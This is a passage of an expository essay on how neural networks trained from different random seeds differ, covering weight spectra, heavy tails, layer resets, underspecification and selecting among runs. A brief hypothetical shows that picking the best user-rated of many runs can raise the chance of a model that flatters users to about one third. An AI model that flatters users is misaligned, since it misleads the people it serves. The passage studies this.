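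Networks with one hidden layer are partly protected against this. Half of the neurons can implement one solution and half the other, and the average of two functions that fit the labels also fits them. But training may not find that mixture, and the argument does not extend to deeper networks, whose output is not a simple average over all their neurons.

Large learning rates do not always make networks trained from different seeds diverge from one another. In a network with one hidden layer and one training example, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance could fall even while training oscillated. Vyas and colleagues saw the same early fluctuations in the loss at different widths when they used the maximal-update parametrization. With the standard parametrization, the loss spiked suddenly at different times for different widths, and networks of some widths failed to converge at a learning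 rate that worked for others.

Seed variation also depends on the amount of data. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's model of a two-layer linear network of width n, the total variance over P training examples is of order P/n, and the approximation fails when P becomes comparable to n. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, about twelve times a width of 4,096. Real images have more structure than the model's data, so this ratio is only a rough sign that the approximation may fail. Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained eight convolutional networks at each width on CIFAR-10, and wider networks had lower variance at equal training accuracy. Narrower networks also learned more slowly, even after averaging over seeds.

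Rare failures are the hardest case for this kind of argument, because bounds such as Glasgow and Bruna's limit the squared gap averaged over inputs. That average can be 0.0001 even when the gap is 1 on one input in 10,000.

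## What training changes in the spectra of weight matrices

A trained network's output can lie many standard deviations from anything the initialization ensemble produces, but its weight matrices often look much less unusual. Researchers compare trained matrices with random ones, using random matrix theory, which describes how large matrices with independent random entries behave. They treat the differences as signs of learning. A trained matrix can show no such differences and still contain structure that came from training.

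### The Marchenko-Pastur law

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Among all inputs of length 1, some direction gives the longest output, and the length of that output is the largest singular value of W. The next singular value is the greatest length available from inputs perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction, called its singular vectors. The whole set of singular values is the matrix's spectrum. (Some papers use the squares of these numbers, which are eigenvalues of WᵀW.)

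Take a matrix with 250 rows and N = 1,000 columns, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Its aspect ratio c is 250/1,000, or 1/4. As such a matrix grows with c fixed, the histogram of its singular values approaches the density

p(x) = √(4c − (x² − 1 − c)²) / (πcx), for x between 1 − √c and 1 + √c.

This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, in the form used in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011). With c = 1/4, the singular values fill the range from 0.5 to 1.5.

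A single large matrix shows this law because random fluctuations in the histogram shrink as the number of singular values grows. They shrink unusually fast because the singular values of a random matrix are spaced more evenly than independent values would be. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) gives a formula for how much the number of singular values in a stretch of the spectrum varies. In a stretch expected to contain 100, the standard deviation is about 1.2, compared with 10 if the values were independent. Someone who knows only the initialization code can therefore use the ensemble to predict the spectrum of a particular untrained matrix with confidence.

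The law also holds for many ensembles. Thamm and colleagues note that starting weights drawn from a uniform distribution give the same spectrum as Gaussian ones. This makes the prediction robust, but it also makes the spectrum a poor way to tell one random matrix from another.

### A learned component that leaves no trace in the spectrum

Suppose that training adds a single learned component to the random matrix X, so that

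W = X + s u vᵀ.

Here v is the input direction and u is the output direction, both unit vectors, and s is the component's strength. The added term takes the part of an input that lies along v, multiplies it by s, and outputs the result along u. It is called a rank-one term because it has only one nonzero singular value.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that the component becomes visible in the spectrum only above a threshold. If s is greater than c^(1/4), the largest singular value of W approaches

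√((1 + s²)(c + s²)) / s

as the matrix grows. If s is smaller, the largest singular value approaches 1 + √c, exactly as it would without the component. For our matrix the threshold is about 0.71. A component of strength 1 produces an outlier near 1.58, just above the edge of the bulk at 1.5, while one of strength 0.5 produces no outlier.

The theorem also gives the directions of the top singular vectors of W. The overlaps in the table are the squared cosines between these vectors and the true u and v, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means perpendicular. The last column takes v as the input and compares the component's effect along u with the random contribution of X in the same direction.

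| Strength s | Largest singular value | Overlap with u | Overlap with v | Effect along u, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 1.51 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 32 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 63 |

In the first row, neither the largest singular value nor its directions reveal the component. Yet for the input v, the component adds 0.5 to the output along u, while X adds random noise with a standard deviation of only 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. A later layer that reads the output along u could easily detect the component. For an input in a random direction, the component adds about 0.016, too little to distinguish from the noise.

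The component is hard to see because it is spread over all 250,000 weights. It changes a typical weight by about 0.001, compared with a typical starting size of 0.032, and accounts for only 0.1% of the sum of the squared weights.

Making the matrix larger does not help the spectral test, because the threshold depends only on the aspect ratio. The noise along any one direction, however, falls as 1/√N. With N = 10,000 and the same aspect ratio, a component of strength 0.5 is 50 times as large as the noise along u but still produces no outlier.

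### Training settings that preserve or change the spectrum

Gradient descent naturally produces components of roughly this form. Take a network with one hidden layer, weights wᵢ into unit i and weight aᵢ out of it. The first step changes wᵢ in proportion to

aᵢ × average over the examples of (y − f(x)) φ′(wᵢ·x) x.

If we replace the slope φ′ by its mean, the average is the same vector for every unit. Each row of the weight matrix then moves along the same input direction by an amount proportional to its aᵢ, so the change has rank one. Its strength grows with the learning rate.

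According to Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) shows that one sufficiently large gradient step can take a network out of the kernel regime, and proves that an outlier aligned with the target appears once the step is large enough. This threshold is mathematically similar to the one in our example, although a gradient depends on the random weights and our component does not.

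Wang and colleagues then followed a tanh network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units to the end of training on 2,000 artificial examples. The labels depended mainly on one direction in the input, with some noise added. Every run started from the same weights, and only the optimizer and the learning rate differed.

| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
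| Gradient descent on all examples | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged bulk |
| Gradient descent on small batches | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged bulk |
| Gradient descent on small batches | 22.0 | 0.238 | Bulk and one outlier |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |

The two networks with unchanged spectra had larger errors than the linear approximation around the starting weights, which had an error of 0.319, and the other two had smaller errors. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually. The outlier appeared only above a certain rate, and the top singular vector lined up with the relevant input direction at about the same rate.

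Small convolutional networks trained to distinguish two CIFAR categories showed a similar order in the spectrum of the tangent kernel. Full-batch gradient descent left the spectrum unchanged and reached a test accuracy of 79%. Training with small batches produced a heavier tail and 84% accuracy, and Adam produced a still heavier tail and 86.4%.

For full gradient descent, Wang and colleagues also proved that the bulk cannot change in the limit if the hidden layer is wide enough relative to the input. Their theorem covers training only the hidden layer with a bounded learning rate. On a suitable scale, the sum of the squared weight changes stays below a constant as the matrix grows, while the sum of the squared starting weights grows in proportion to the width. Changes of bounded total size can noticeably move only a few singular values, so the histogram stays the same. Wang and colleagues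 point out that outliers can still appear, so an unchanged bulk is weak evidence that a network has stayed in the kernel regime.

### Random-looking bulks in trained image networks

Thamm and colleagues applied the comparison to networks trained on real photographs. They trained their main example, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, on CIFAR-10 until it labelled every training picture correctly. It then labelled about 55% of the test pictures correctly. In the weight matrix of the second hidden layer, most singular values still followed a slightly adjusted Marchenko-Pastur curve, and some larger ones lay above it.

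Thamm and colleagues then used finer tests. The gaps between neighbouring singular values of a random matrix follow a known curve, whatever the distribution of the entries. They compared that curve with the gaps in 22 layers, including layers from the published image networks AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, and could not reject it at the 5% significance level in any layer. They also tested the singular vectors, whose entries should follow a bell curve if the matrix is random, and found deviations, mainly in the vectors that belong to the largest singular values.

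The tests used by Thamm and colleagues can miss changes from training that improve accuracy. This is a reason for caution about their conclusion that most of a trained weight matrix contains no relevant information. They trained more networks of the same design with a setting that controls how far the weights move. In the network closest to the kernel regime, the second hidden layer passed every test, including the one on singular vectors, and the network reached a test accuracy of 50.4%. When they restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%.

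They explain that the change is small, so the random starting matrix dominates the statistics. Subtracting the starting matrix from the trained one showed that the change consisted of a random-looking bulk and a few strong directions. The same subtraction would work in our example, where W − X is exactly the learned component. But it requires the starting weights, which someone who has only the finished network doesn't have.

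Their other caveat is that the comparison may not work for all training data. If a network learns to imitate perfectly a second network of the same design with random weights, its weight matrices are indistinguishable from random ones, even though it has learned everything there was to learn. Thamm and colleagues think the comparison works for image classification because the rule that separates the images fits into a few strong directions. They leave open how far this extends to other problems.

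Smaller singular values sometimes matter too. In the network whose weights moved furthest, the vectors of the smallest singular values also failed the randomness test. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) cites a later study of transformers by the same three physicists under the title *Small singular values matter*.

### The dispute over heavy tails

A random bulk with a few outliers describes the spectra of many large networks poorly. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined published image networks such as AlexNet and Inception, as well as smaller ones they trained themselves. In small or old networks, a clear edge separated the bulk from the outliers. In nearly every modern network they examined, the spectrum had a heavy tail, meaning that large values became rarer only slowly and no edge separated them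 from the rest.

Researchers usually describe such a tail by a power law, in which the density of the squared singular values λ falls as λ^(−α). *Diffract* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to new subjects, cites 1.5 to 3.5 as a common range for α in trained networks. If α is 2.5, values above a given threshold in the tail are about 32 times as common as values above ten times that threshold. In our example, the Marchenko-Pastur law keeps the singular values between 0.5 and 1.5, so the largest squared value is at most nine times the smallest.

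Martin and Mahoney interpret heavy tails as the result of implicit self-regularization during training, which they argue helps the network do well on new data. They arrange spectra in a sequence of phases, from random-like through a bulk with outliers to heavy-tailed, with another phase in which a few huge values dominate. In a small version of AlexNet, reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 moved the spectra of the fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose along the way. However, batch size affects many aspects of training, so the experiment does not show that the heavy tails improved accuracy.

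Thamm and colleagues agreed that the tails are heavy but rejected a power law in six of the eight layers they tested. In one of the six, the simple power law narrowly passed the first test but fitted worse than a truncated version, which falls off faster at the far end. They regard the fitted exponent as a useful summary of a spectrum but doubt that trained matrices belong to an ensemble of heavy-tailed random matrices. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) builds on Martin and Mahoney's work but accepts that truncated power laws can give a more informative fit to weight spectra.

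Wang and colleagues questioned the link between heavy-tailed weight spectra and accuracy. One of their networks had a heavy-tailed spectrum after training but an R² score of −0.48, so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. They also produced untrained networks with heavy-tailed weights that performed badly. In another experiment, where the labels depended on five directions in the input, training with Adam gave the weights a heavy tail, and the top 100 singular directions lined up closely with those five. This network also did better on new data than those trained by gradient descent. Wang and colleagues concluded that a heavy tail goes with good performance only when its directions match the ones that matter for the task.

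I find this account of the evidence the most convincing because it explains both the correlation and the exceptions. Competent training on a complicated task has to change the weights in many directions, which produces a heavy tail, but other causes can produce one too. In direct inference, a heavy tail puts a network in a reference class where good performance may be common, but knowing how the tail arose can defeat the inference that the network performs well.

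Work on language models still uses the correlation between heavier tails and better models. *HTMuon* (2026) cites it as the motivation for modifying Muon, a training algorithm. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes WeightWatcher, a tool that applies Martin and Mahoney's theory to a trained network without needing its data.

In transformers, the design behind most language models, it is also unclear where the bulk ends. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value, calculates the Marchenko-Pastur edge from it and counts everything above the edge as learned. The paper calls this threshold approximate, because trained transformer weights are not Gaussian random matrices and may have heavy tails. *Diffract* uses a rescaled version of the same edge. Both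 methods can identify strong directions, but neither justifies treating everything below the edge as noise, since even in the ideal case of our example a component of strength 0.5 lies below it.

A singular value's size and its importance for a task can also change separately. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of tweets, they tracked a matrix of similarities between its internal responses to different tweets. The matrix's largest eigenvalue fell and then rose, while the corresponding eigenvector became more closely aligned with the correct labels.

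### Resetting and redrawing layers

Spectral tests check whether a matrix looks like a draw from the initialization ensemble. A more direct experiment is to replace a trained layer with an actual draw and observe the effect. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) either reset a layer to its initial random weights or redrew its weights from the same distribution. They kept the trained weights in the other layers and did no further training.

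In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits, redrawing any single layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer also reduced accuracy severely, but resetting any one of the later layers had almost no effect.

Such a later layer can have nearly the same spectrum before and after a redraw. In the reset network, the layer is an exact draw from the initialization ensemble and the network works, but replacing it with another draw from the same ensemble ruins the network. The other layers probably adapted to this layer's particular random weights during training.

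Our example matrix shows how that can happen. Before training, a signal of length 1 from the layer below typically produces an output of length 0.5. If the layer below learns to send its signal along the direction that the matrix stretches most, the output has length 1.5, even though no weight in the matrix has changed. Redrawing the matrix returns the length to about 0.5 and points the output in a new random direction that the layers above have not been trained to use. The trained combination of the two layers is therefore not typical of a pair of independent draws, even though each draw of the matrix is typical of the ensemble.

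Wider networks tolerated resets better, and the pattern was less pronounced on CIFAR-10 than on digits, which are an easier task. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether the layer could be reset. This fits the earlier example, in which changing each weight by about 3% of its typical size had a large effect because of the direction of the change.

Residual networks, whose skip connections carry the signal around each block of layers, behaved differently. The table shows the average effect of resetting one block at a time, excluding the first block of each stage.

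| Network and data | Error of the trained network | Average error after resetting one block |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% |

The blocks that tolerated a reset generally also tolerated a redraw. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates in those blocks, so the random weights have little effect on the signal. The initialization ensemble is a reasonable stand-in for such blocks when assessing overall accuracy.

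That conclusion holds for one block at a time. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually robust layers together, most of the networks they tried performed poorly. By choosing the layers carefully, they could reset up to about half of them at once. The whole network therefore need not be close to a random one, even if each layer can be replaced on its own. These networks are small by present standards, and the results may not carry over to large language models.

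### Typical in which respect

Whether a trained matrix is typical of the initialization ensemble depends on the statistic used. The histogram of singular values, the gaps between them and the entries of most singular vectors can match the random baseline even when the few directions that encode the learned function do not. A distribution fitted only to the trained singular values would not capture that function either, because rotating a matrix can completely change its output for a given input without changing its singular values.

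Agreement on one statistic supports a prediction about another only if there is some reason to connect the two. This is Pollock's projectibility requirement applied in a different setting. The Marchenko-Pastur law supports predictions about quantities that depend only on a layer's singular values, such as the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch any signal, but not about how the layer treats the signals it actually receives.

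For those, a better statistic uses the signals themselves. In our example, a random matrix turns a given input of length 1 into an output of length 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 over draws of the matrix. With the hidden component of strength 0.5, the input v gives an output of length about 0.71, which is nine standard deviations longer than expected from a random matrix. The tester can measure this without knowing u or the starting weights, but has to try an input close to v, and a random input of length 1 is almost never close to it.

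## How much real training runs differ, and what selection among them does

The theory of wide networks predicts how much runs differ only under conditions that many practical recipes do not meet. Researchers can measure the differences directly by training the same recipe many times with different seeds. They have done this with tens of thousands of runs for small image classifiers, and with between ten and a thousand for small language models. The size of the differences depends heavily on what they measured.

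### Accuracy on ordinary test data

The best and worst of Jordan's 60,000 image classifiers differed by 1.4 percentage points in test-set accuracy. This is a large gap for the field, since less than 1 point separated the two leading methods for most of CIFAR-10's history. To check whether the higher-scoring runs had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best run on one half did not beat the average on the other.

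A test set is only a sample of the pictures a network might receive, and after full training the networks make their errors on different pictures almost independently. A network's score is therefore like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of coins with different biases. If a share εᵢ of runs mislabel picture i, independent errors on n pictures give the score a variance of

[ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]/n².

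This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Only the excess over the prediction reflects differences in quality between networks, and from it Jordan estimated that accuracy on the whole population of such pictures has a standard deviation of 0.033 points across seeds.

The table compares this recipe with a shorter version and with two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018. Jordan fine-tuned each size 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The last column is the square of the inferred figure divided by the square of the measured one.

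| Training | Measured standard deviation (points) | Inferred standard deviation on the population | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Networks really differ in accuracy when training is short, or when the network is BERT-large, whose fine-tuning is unstable. They also differ when tested on unfamiliar kinds of input. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on the standard validation photographs, but 0.257 points on a collection of sketches. The best and worst of 50 such networks should therefore differ by more than 1 point on sketches. Jordan could not explain why the spread grows when the test data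 differ from the training data.

Class-wise calibration explains the noise on an ordinary test set. It means that among the pictures that 30–40% of trained networks label "cat", about 30–40% really are cats. In a task with two labels, if a share q of the networks give a picture the first label, that label is right with probability q, so a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error across networks is half that, q(1 − q). If errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of the score on a test set of n pictures is therefore about half the error rate divided by n. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 pictures gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

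Jordan found that this formula closely predicted the spread on 511 two-label versions of CIFAR-10. It needs only an error rate, which can come from a single run, so this is one of the few cases where we can learn about the spread of a run ensemble from one network, although that spread is mostly noise in the test.

Two randomly chosen networks also disagree about a picture with probability 2q(1 − q), so they disagree about as often as each is wrong. By this rule, two networks that are both about 94% accurate still label about 6% of pictures differently. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) had conjectured such a rule in *Distributional Generalization* for classifiers of the same type that fit all their training examples. The rule holds less well on inputs unlike the training data.

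### Networks with equal scores and different features

If networks of equal accuracy fail on different inputs, averaging their outputs should help. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten networks of one design on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with 100 categories. The networks had a mean accuracy of 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%. Training the sum of the ten networks as one big network gave only 68.9%, so the larger number of weights does not explain the gain.

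Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that an object usually has several features that identify it, and the seed decides which of them a network learns. A network might learn to recognize cars by their wheels and never learn to use the headlights. Suppose each category has two such features, a network learns one of them, and a share μ of pictures show only one. The network then fails on about half of those pictures. They proved that, on artificial data with this kind of structure, a single network has an error rate between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, while the average of enough networks has an error rate of at most 0.01μ.

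In this model, the error rate is nearly the same across seeds, but the learned features differ. The proof covers only a small convolutional network, though the experiments support the idea behind it. On artificial data without multiple features, averaging did not help, even though the scores varied more from seed to seed than on CIFAR-100.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, named the general problem. A training recipe is underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* warns that the behavior of these networks in use can vary from one training run to the next, even though engineers often treat them as equivalent.

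In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

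The low scorers had apparently learned to assume that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. This shortcut works well enough on the training data that ordinary test scores barely depend on whether a network uses it, but McCoy and colleagues chose test sentences for which it fails. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 networks, one that used syntax with some success and one that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. It cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins, or low-lying regions, of the loss.

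These runs were less independent than fully retrained networks would have been. On average, two of the networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the ordinary test sentences, well above the roughly 84% expected from Nakkiran and Bansal's rule. The shared pretrained weights probably account for much of the excess agreement. The 100 runs therefore represent only fine-tuning runs from one copy of BERT, and a different copy might produce different proportions.

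### Gender bias across pretraining runs

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) varied the pretraining as well, by training BERT from scratch with 25 seeds. In one test, the models identified which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to with 62.6% accuracy, give or take 1.2 points. The researchers also measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's treatment of 60 occupations and the gender balance of those occupations. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed. Someone who examined only one copy of BERT could therefore have concluded that the recipe produces either hardly any bias of this kind or a great deal.

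A later result suggests some caution about these numbers. In PolyPythias, a set of language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on measures of gender bias. They attributed these to small, unreliable benchmarks and doubted that the models' bias really differed so much. Applying Jordan's split, by scoring each seed on 30 of the occupations and checking whether the ranking holds on the other 30, would help show whether the differences are real.

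Changing the training recipe can still change bias systematically. Sellam and colleagues trained all 25 models further on sentences with male and female pronouns swapped, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Comparing each model with its earlier version removed most of the variation between seeds and made the improvement easy to detect.

### Distributions with two peaks

So far the outcomes have been either tightly grouped or widely spread. For some abilities, though, the runs fall into two separate groups, and the mean doesn't describe either group.

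In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs did well on the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between.

They also used Qwen2.5, a family of published language models. Retraining these from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for the version with half a billion parameters.

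| Share of questions in the training data | Scores of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0%, because they failed to answer in the required format |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around or above 25%, the level of guessing |

With 10% questions, the runs of a version three times larger all fell in the upper group. The smaller version's runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss, which varies continuously, so the split is not an artifact of marking each answer right or wrong. But the reset kept most of the pretrained weights, so these runs cover only part of the variation that complete retraining would produce.

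A mean score is misleading here. If 60% of runs score 0% and 40% score 30%, the mean is 12%, which no run comes near. If a slightly larger model reverses these proportions, the mean rises only to 18%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 30%. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden new ability, even though the odds of success changed only gradually. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition experiments. The failed runs of Choi and colleagues' detector of invented answers are a similar case.

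The seed also affects when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the saved checkpoints of the PolyPythias models. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeeded, but at different points in training, and the larger models succeeded earlier on average.

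Within a single run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. The jump coincided with a change in certain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a transformer draws on. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the ability by copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This suggests that some runs that fail at the end of training would succeed if trained longer, so the share of failures depends on when training stops.

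### Differences in word predictions and circuits

Some of a model's predictions are much more reproducible across seeds than others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next word. The models first became more alike, then sharply less alike. Late in training, the larger ones slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and those that carry most of the meaning. Models from different seeds can therefore have similar average losses but make very different predictions for uncommon words.

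Networks that give the same answers can also compute them differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers tested which hidden units carried the answer by replacing the activity of a set of units with the activity produced by a different sequence. They counted the set as sufficient if the output then matched the other sequence's answer in more than 90% of cases. The smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

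A similar test used five small language models that differed only in their seeds. At a threshold of 90%, two attention heads were enough in every model, but at 95% some models needed three. The count therefore depends partly on the threshold. In one language model, the count rose from two to three and returned to two during the second half of training.

Such differences matter to researchers who describe how a network works after studying only one trained copy. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, most such analyses examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. It cites work by Rivière and Trott, who found that the attention heads most important for telling word senses apart were in different layers depending on the seed.

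### What a few runs can establish

Most of these experiments used between 10 and 100 runs, which limits what they can show about uncommon outcomes. As with Choi and colleagues' 59 runs, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n independent runs would all succeed only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
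| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The ten successes at 410 million parameters in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment are thus compatible with a recipe that fails for one seed in four. If we assume that larger models fail no more often than smaller ones, we can add the ten successes at 160 million parameters, and the upper bound on the larger model's failure rate falls to 14%.

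A small number of runs can easily miss a second peak in the distribution of results. If 20% of a recipe's runs fail, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and ten runs will all succeed about 11% of the time. A small standard deviation over three seeds is therefore poor evidence that the distribution has only one peak.

The standard deviation is uncertain too. Even if results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval from ten runs extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the measured value. With three runs, it extends from about 0.5 to 6.3 times.

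The choice of seeds and test examples both introduce error into a result. Sellam and colleagues estimate this error by resampling. They draw a new set of seeds from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, do the same for the test examples, and recalculate the result. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the result could have varied.

One comparison tested whether training BERT from the beginning on sentences with swapped pronouns reduced bias more than adding such sentences at the end of training. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, but resampling the examples as well raised it to 0.132. The evidence for a difference was therefore strong for the 60 occupations tested but weak for occupations in general.

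### Models trained only once

Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an artifact and the procedure that made it. How much a large model's lack of sister runs matters depends on which of the two we want to know about. Someone who wants to know whether this model can add 40-digit numbers can test it. The run ensemble matters for traits that nobody has tested, and for predicting what the next run will produce.

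Smaller models trained by the same recipe can provide evidence about the ensemble. In PolyPythias, the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning developed similarly at all five sizes, which van der Wal and colleagues take as a sign that trends in smaller models reliably predict those in larger ones. But the chance of acquiring an ability can change with size. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer models all failed to add longer numbers, whatever their width, so training more of them would not have revealed the two groups that appeared among deeper models.

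The training record of the large run can also help show whether it is an outlier. Among the 50 runs in PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues identified two with unusual accuracy. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. A developer whose one large run trained smoothly therefore has some reason to think it is not an outlier of that kind, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The training record would not have revealed the shortcut in McCoy and colleagues' networks if the training loss was as uninformative about it as the ordinary test score.

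Partial retraining, as in the Qwen2.5 experiment, is another option. A few groups have gone further. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers trained from different seeds, but these models are not public.

Other developers' models are a poor substitute for sister runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because commercial and research interests determine which ones exist. Developers also tend to withhold runs that went badly, which affects frequencies among published models.

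### Keeping the best of several runs

Bethard recommends treating the seed like the learning rate or any other setting, by trying several and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Twelve of the 85 language-processing papers he examined did this. The chosen network still belongs to the run ensemble, but it is not a random draw from it. Knowing how its developer chose it is a subset defeater for many inferences from the full ensemble.

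If scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the best run rises slowly with the number of runs. The last column of the table is for another trait, whose correlation with the score is 0.5.

| Number of runs | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average shift in the correlated trait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

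The last column follows from writing the trait, in its own standard deviations, as

trait = ρ × score + remainder,

where ρ is the correlation. If the two quantities are jointly Gaussian, the remainder is independent of the score, so choosing a high score leaves it unchanged. On average, the trait therefore shifts by ρ times as much as the score.

A shift of this size can make an uncommon trait common. Suppose the score comes from users' ratings and the trait is a tendency to flatter them. A model counts as a flatterer if its tendency is in the top 5% of the run ensemble (at least 1.64 standard deviations above the mean). If users receive the best-rated of 100 runs, that model's expected tendency is 1.25 standard deviations above the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so its probability of being a flatterer is about one third, compared with 5% for a run picked at random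 from the same recipe.

All this assumes that differences in score reflect real differences between networks. If scores differ between runs only because of noise in the test set, choosing the highest one changes nothing else. Among Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the best of 100 would score about 0.37 points above average on the test set. Only about 5% of the variance in scores between runs reflects quality, so its expected advantage on new images is about 0.02 points.

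Bethard's advice therefore suits some recipes much better than others. For BERT-large, where most of the variance is real, Jordan agrees that repeated fine-tuning is worthwhile. For BERT-base, the top 15% of seeds on the validation data did only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. A developer can check which case applies by testing whether the ranking of seeds holds on fresh data.

When outcomes are two-peaked, selection can hide how unreliable a recipe is. If only one run in five acquires an ability, the best of ten will have it 89% of the time. The developer may be right to publish that run, but someone who repeats the recipe once will probably not get the ability. Developers can also select only on what they measure. McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks spanned only 1.2 points in ordinary test accuracy, so choosing among them by that measure may do little to avoid the shortcut.

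### Screening out bad runs

A developer may only want to reject bad runs rather than find the best one. Suppose that 1% of runs have a serious fault and that a test misses a tenth of the faulty ones. Of 100,000 runs, 1,000 are faulty and 100 of those pass, along with nearly all of the 99,000 good runs, so about 0.1% of the networks that pass are faulty. This is the right base rate for a network that has passed if nothing else distinguishes it. Even if the test also wrongly rejected a fifth of the good runs, the figure would rise only to 0.13%.

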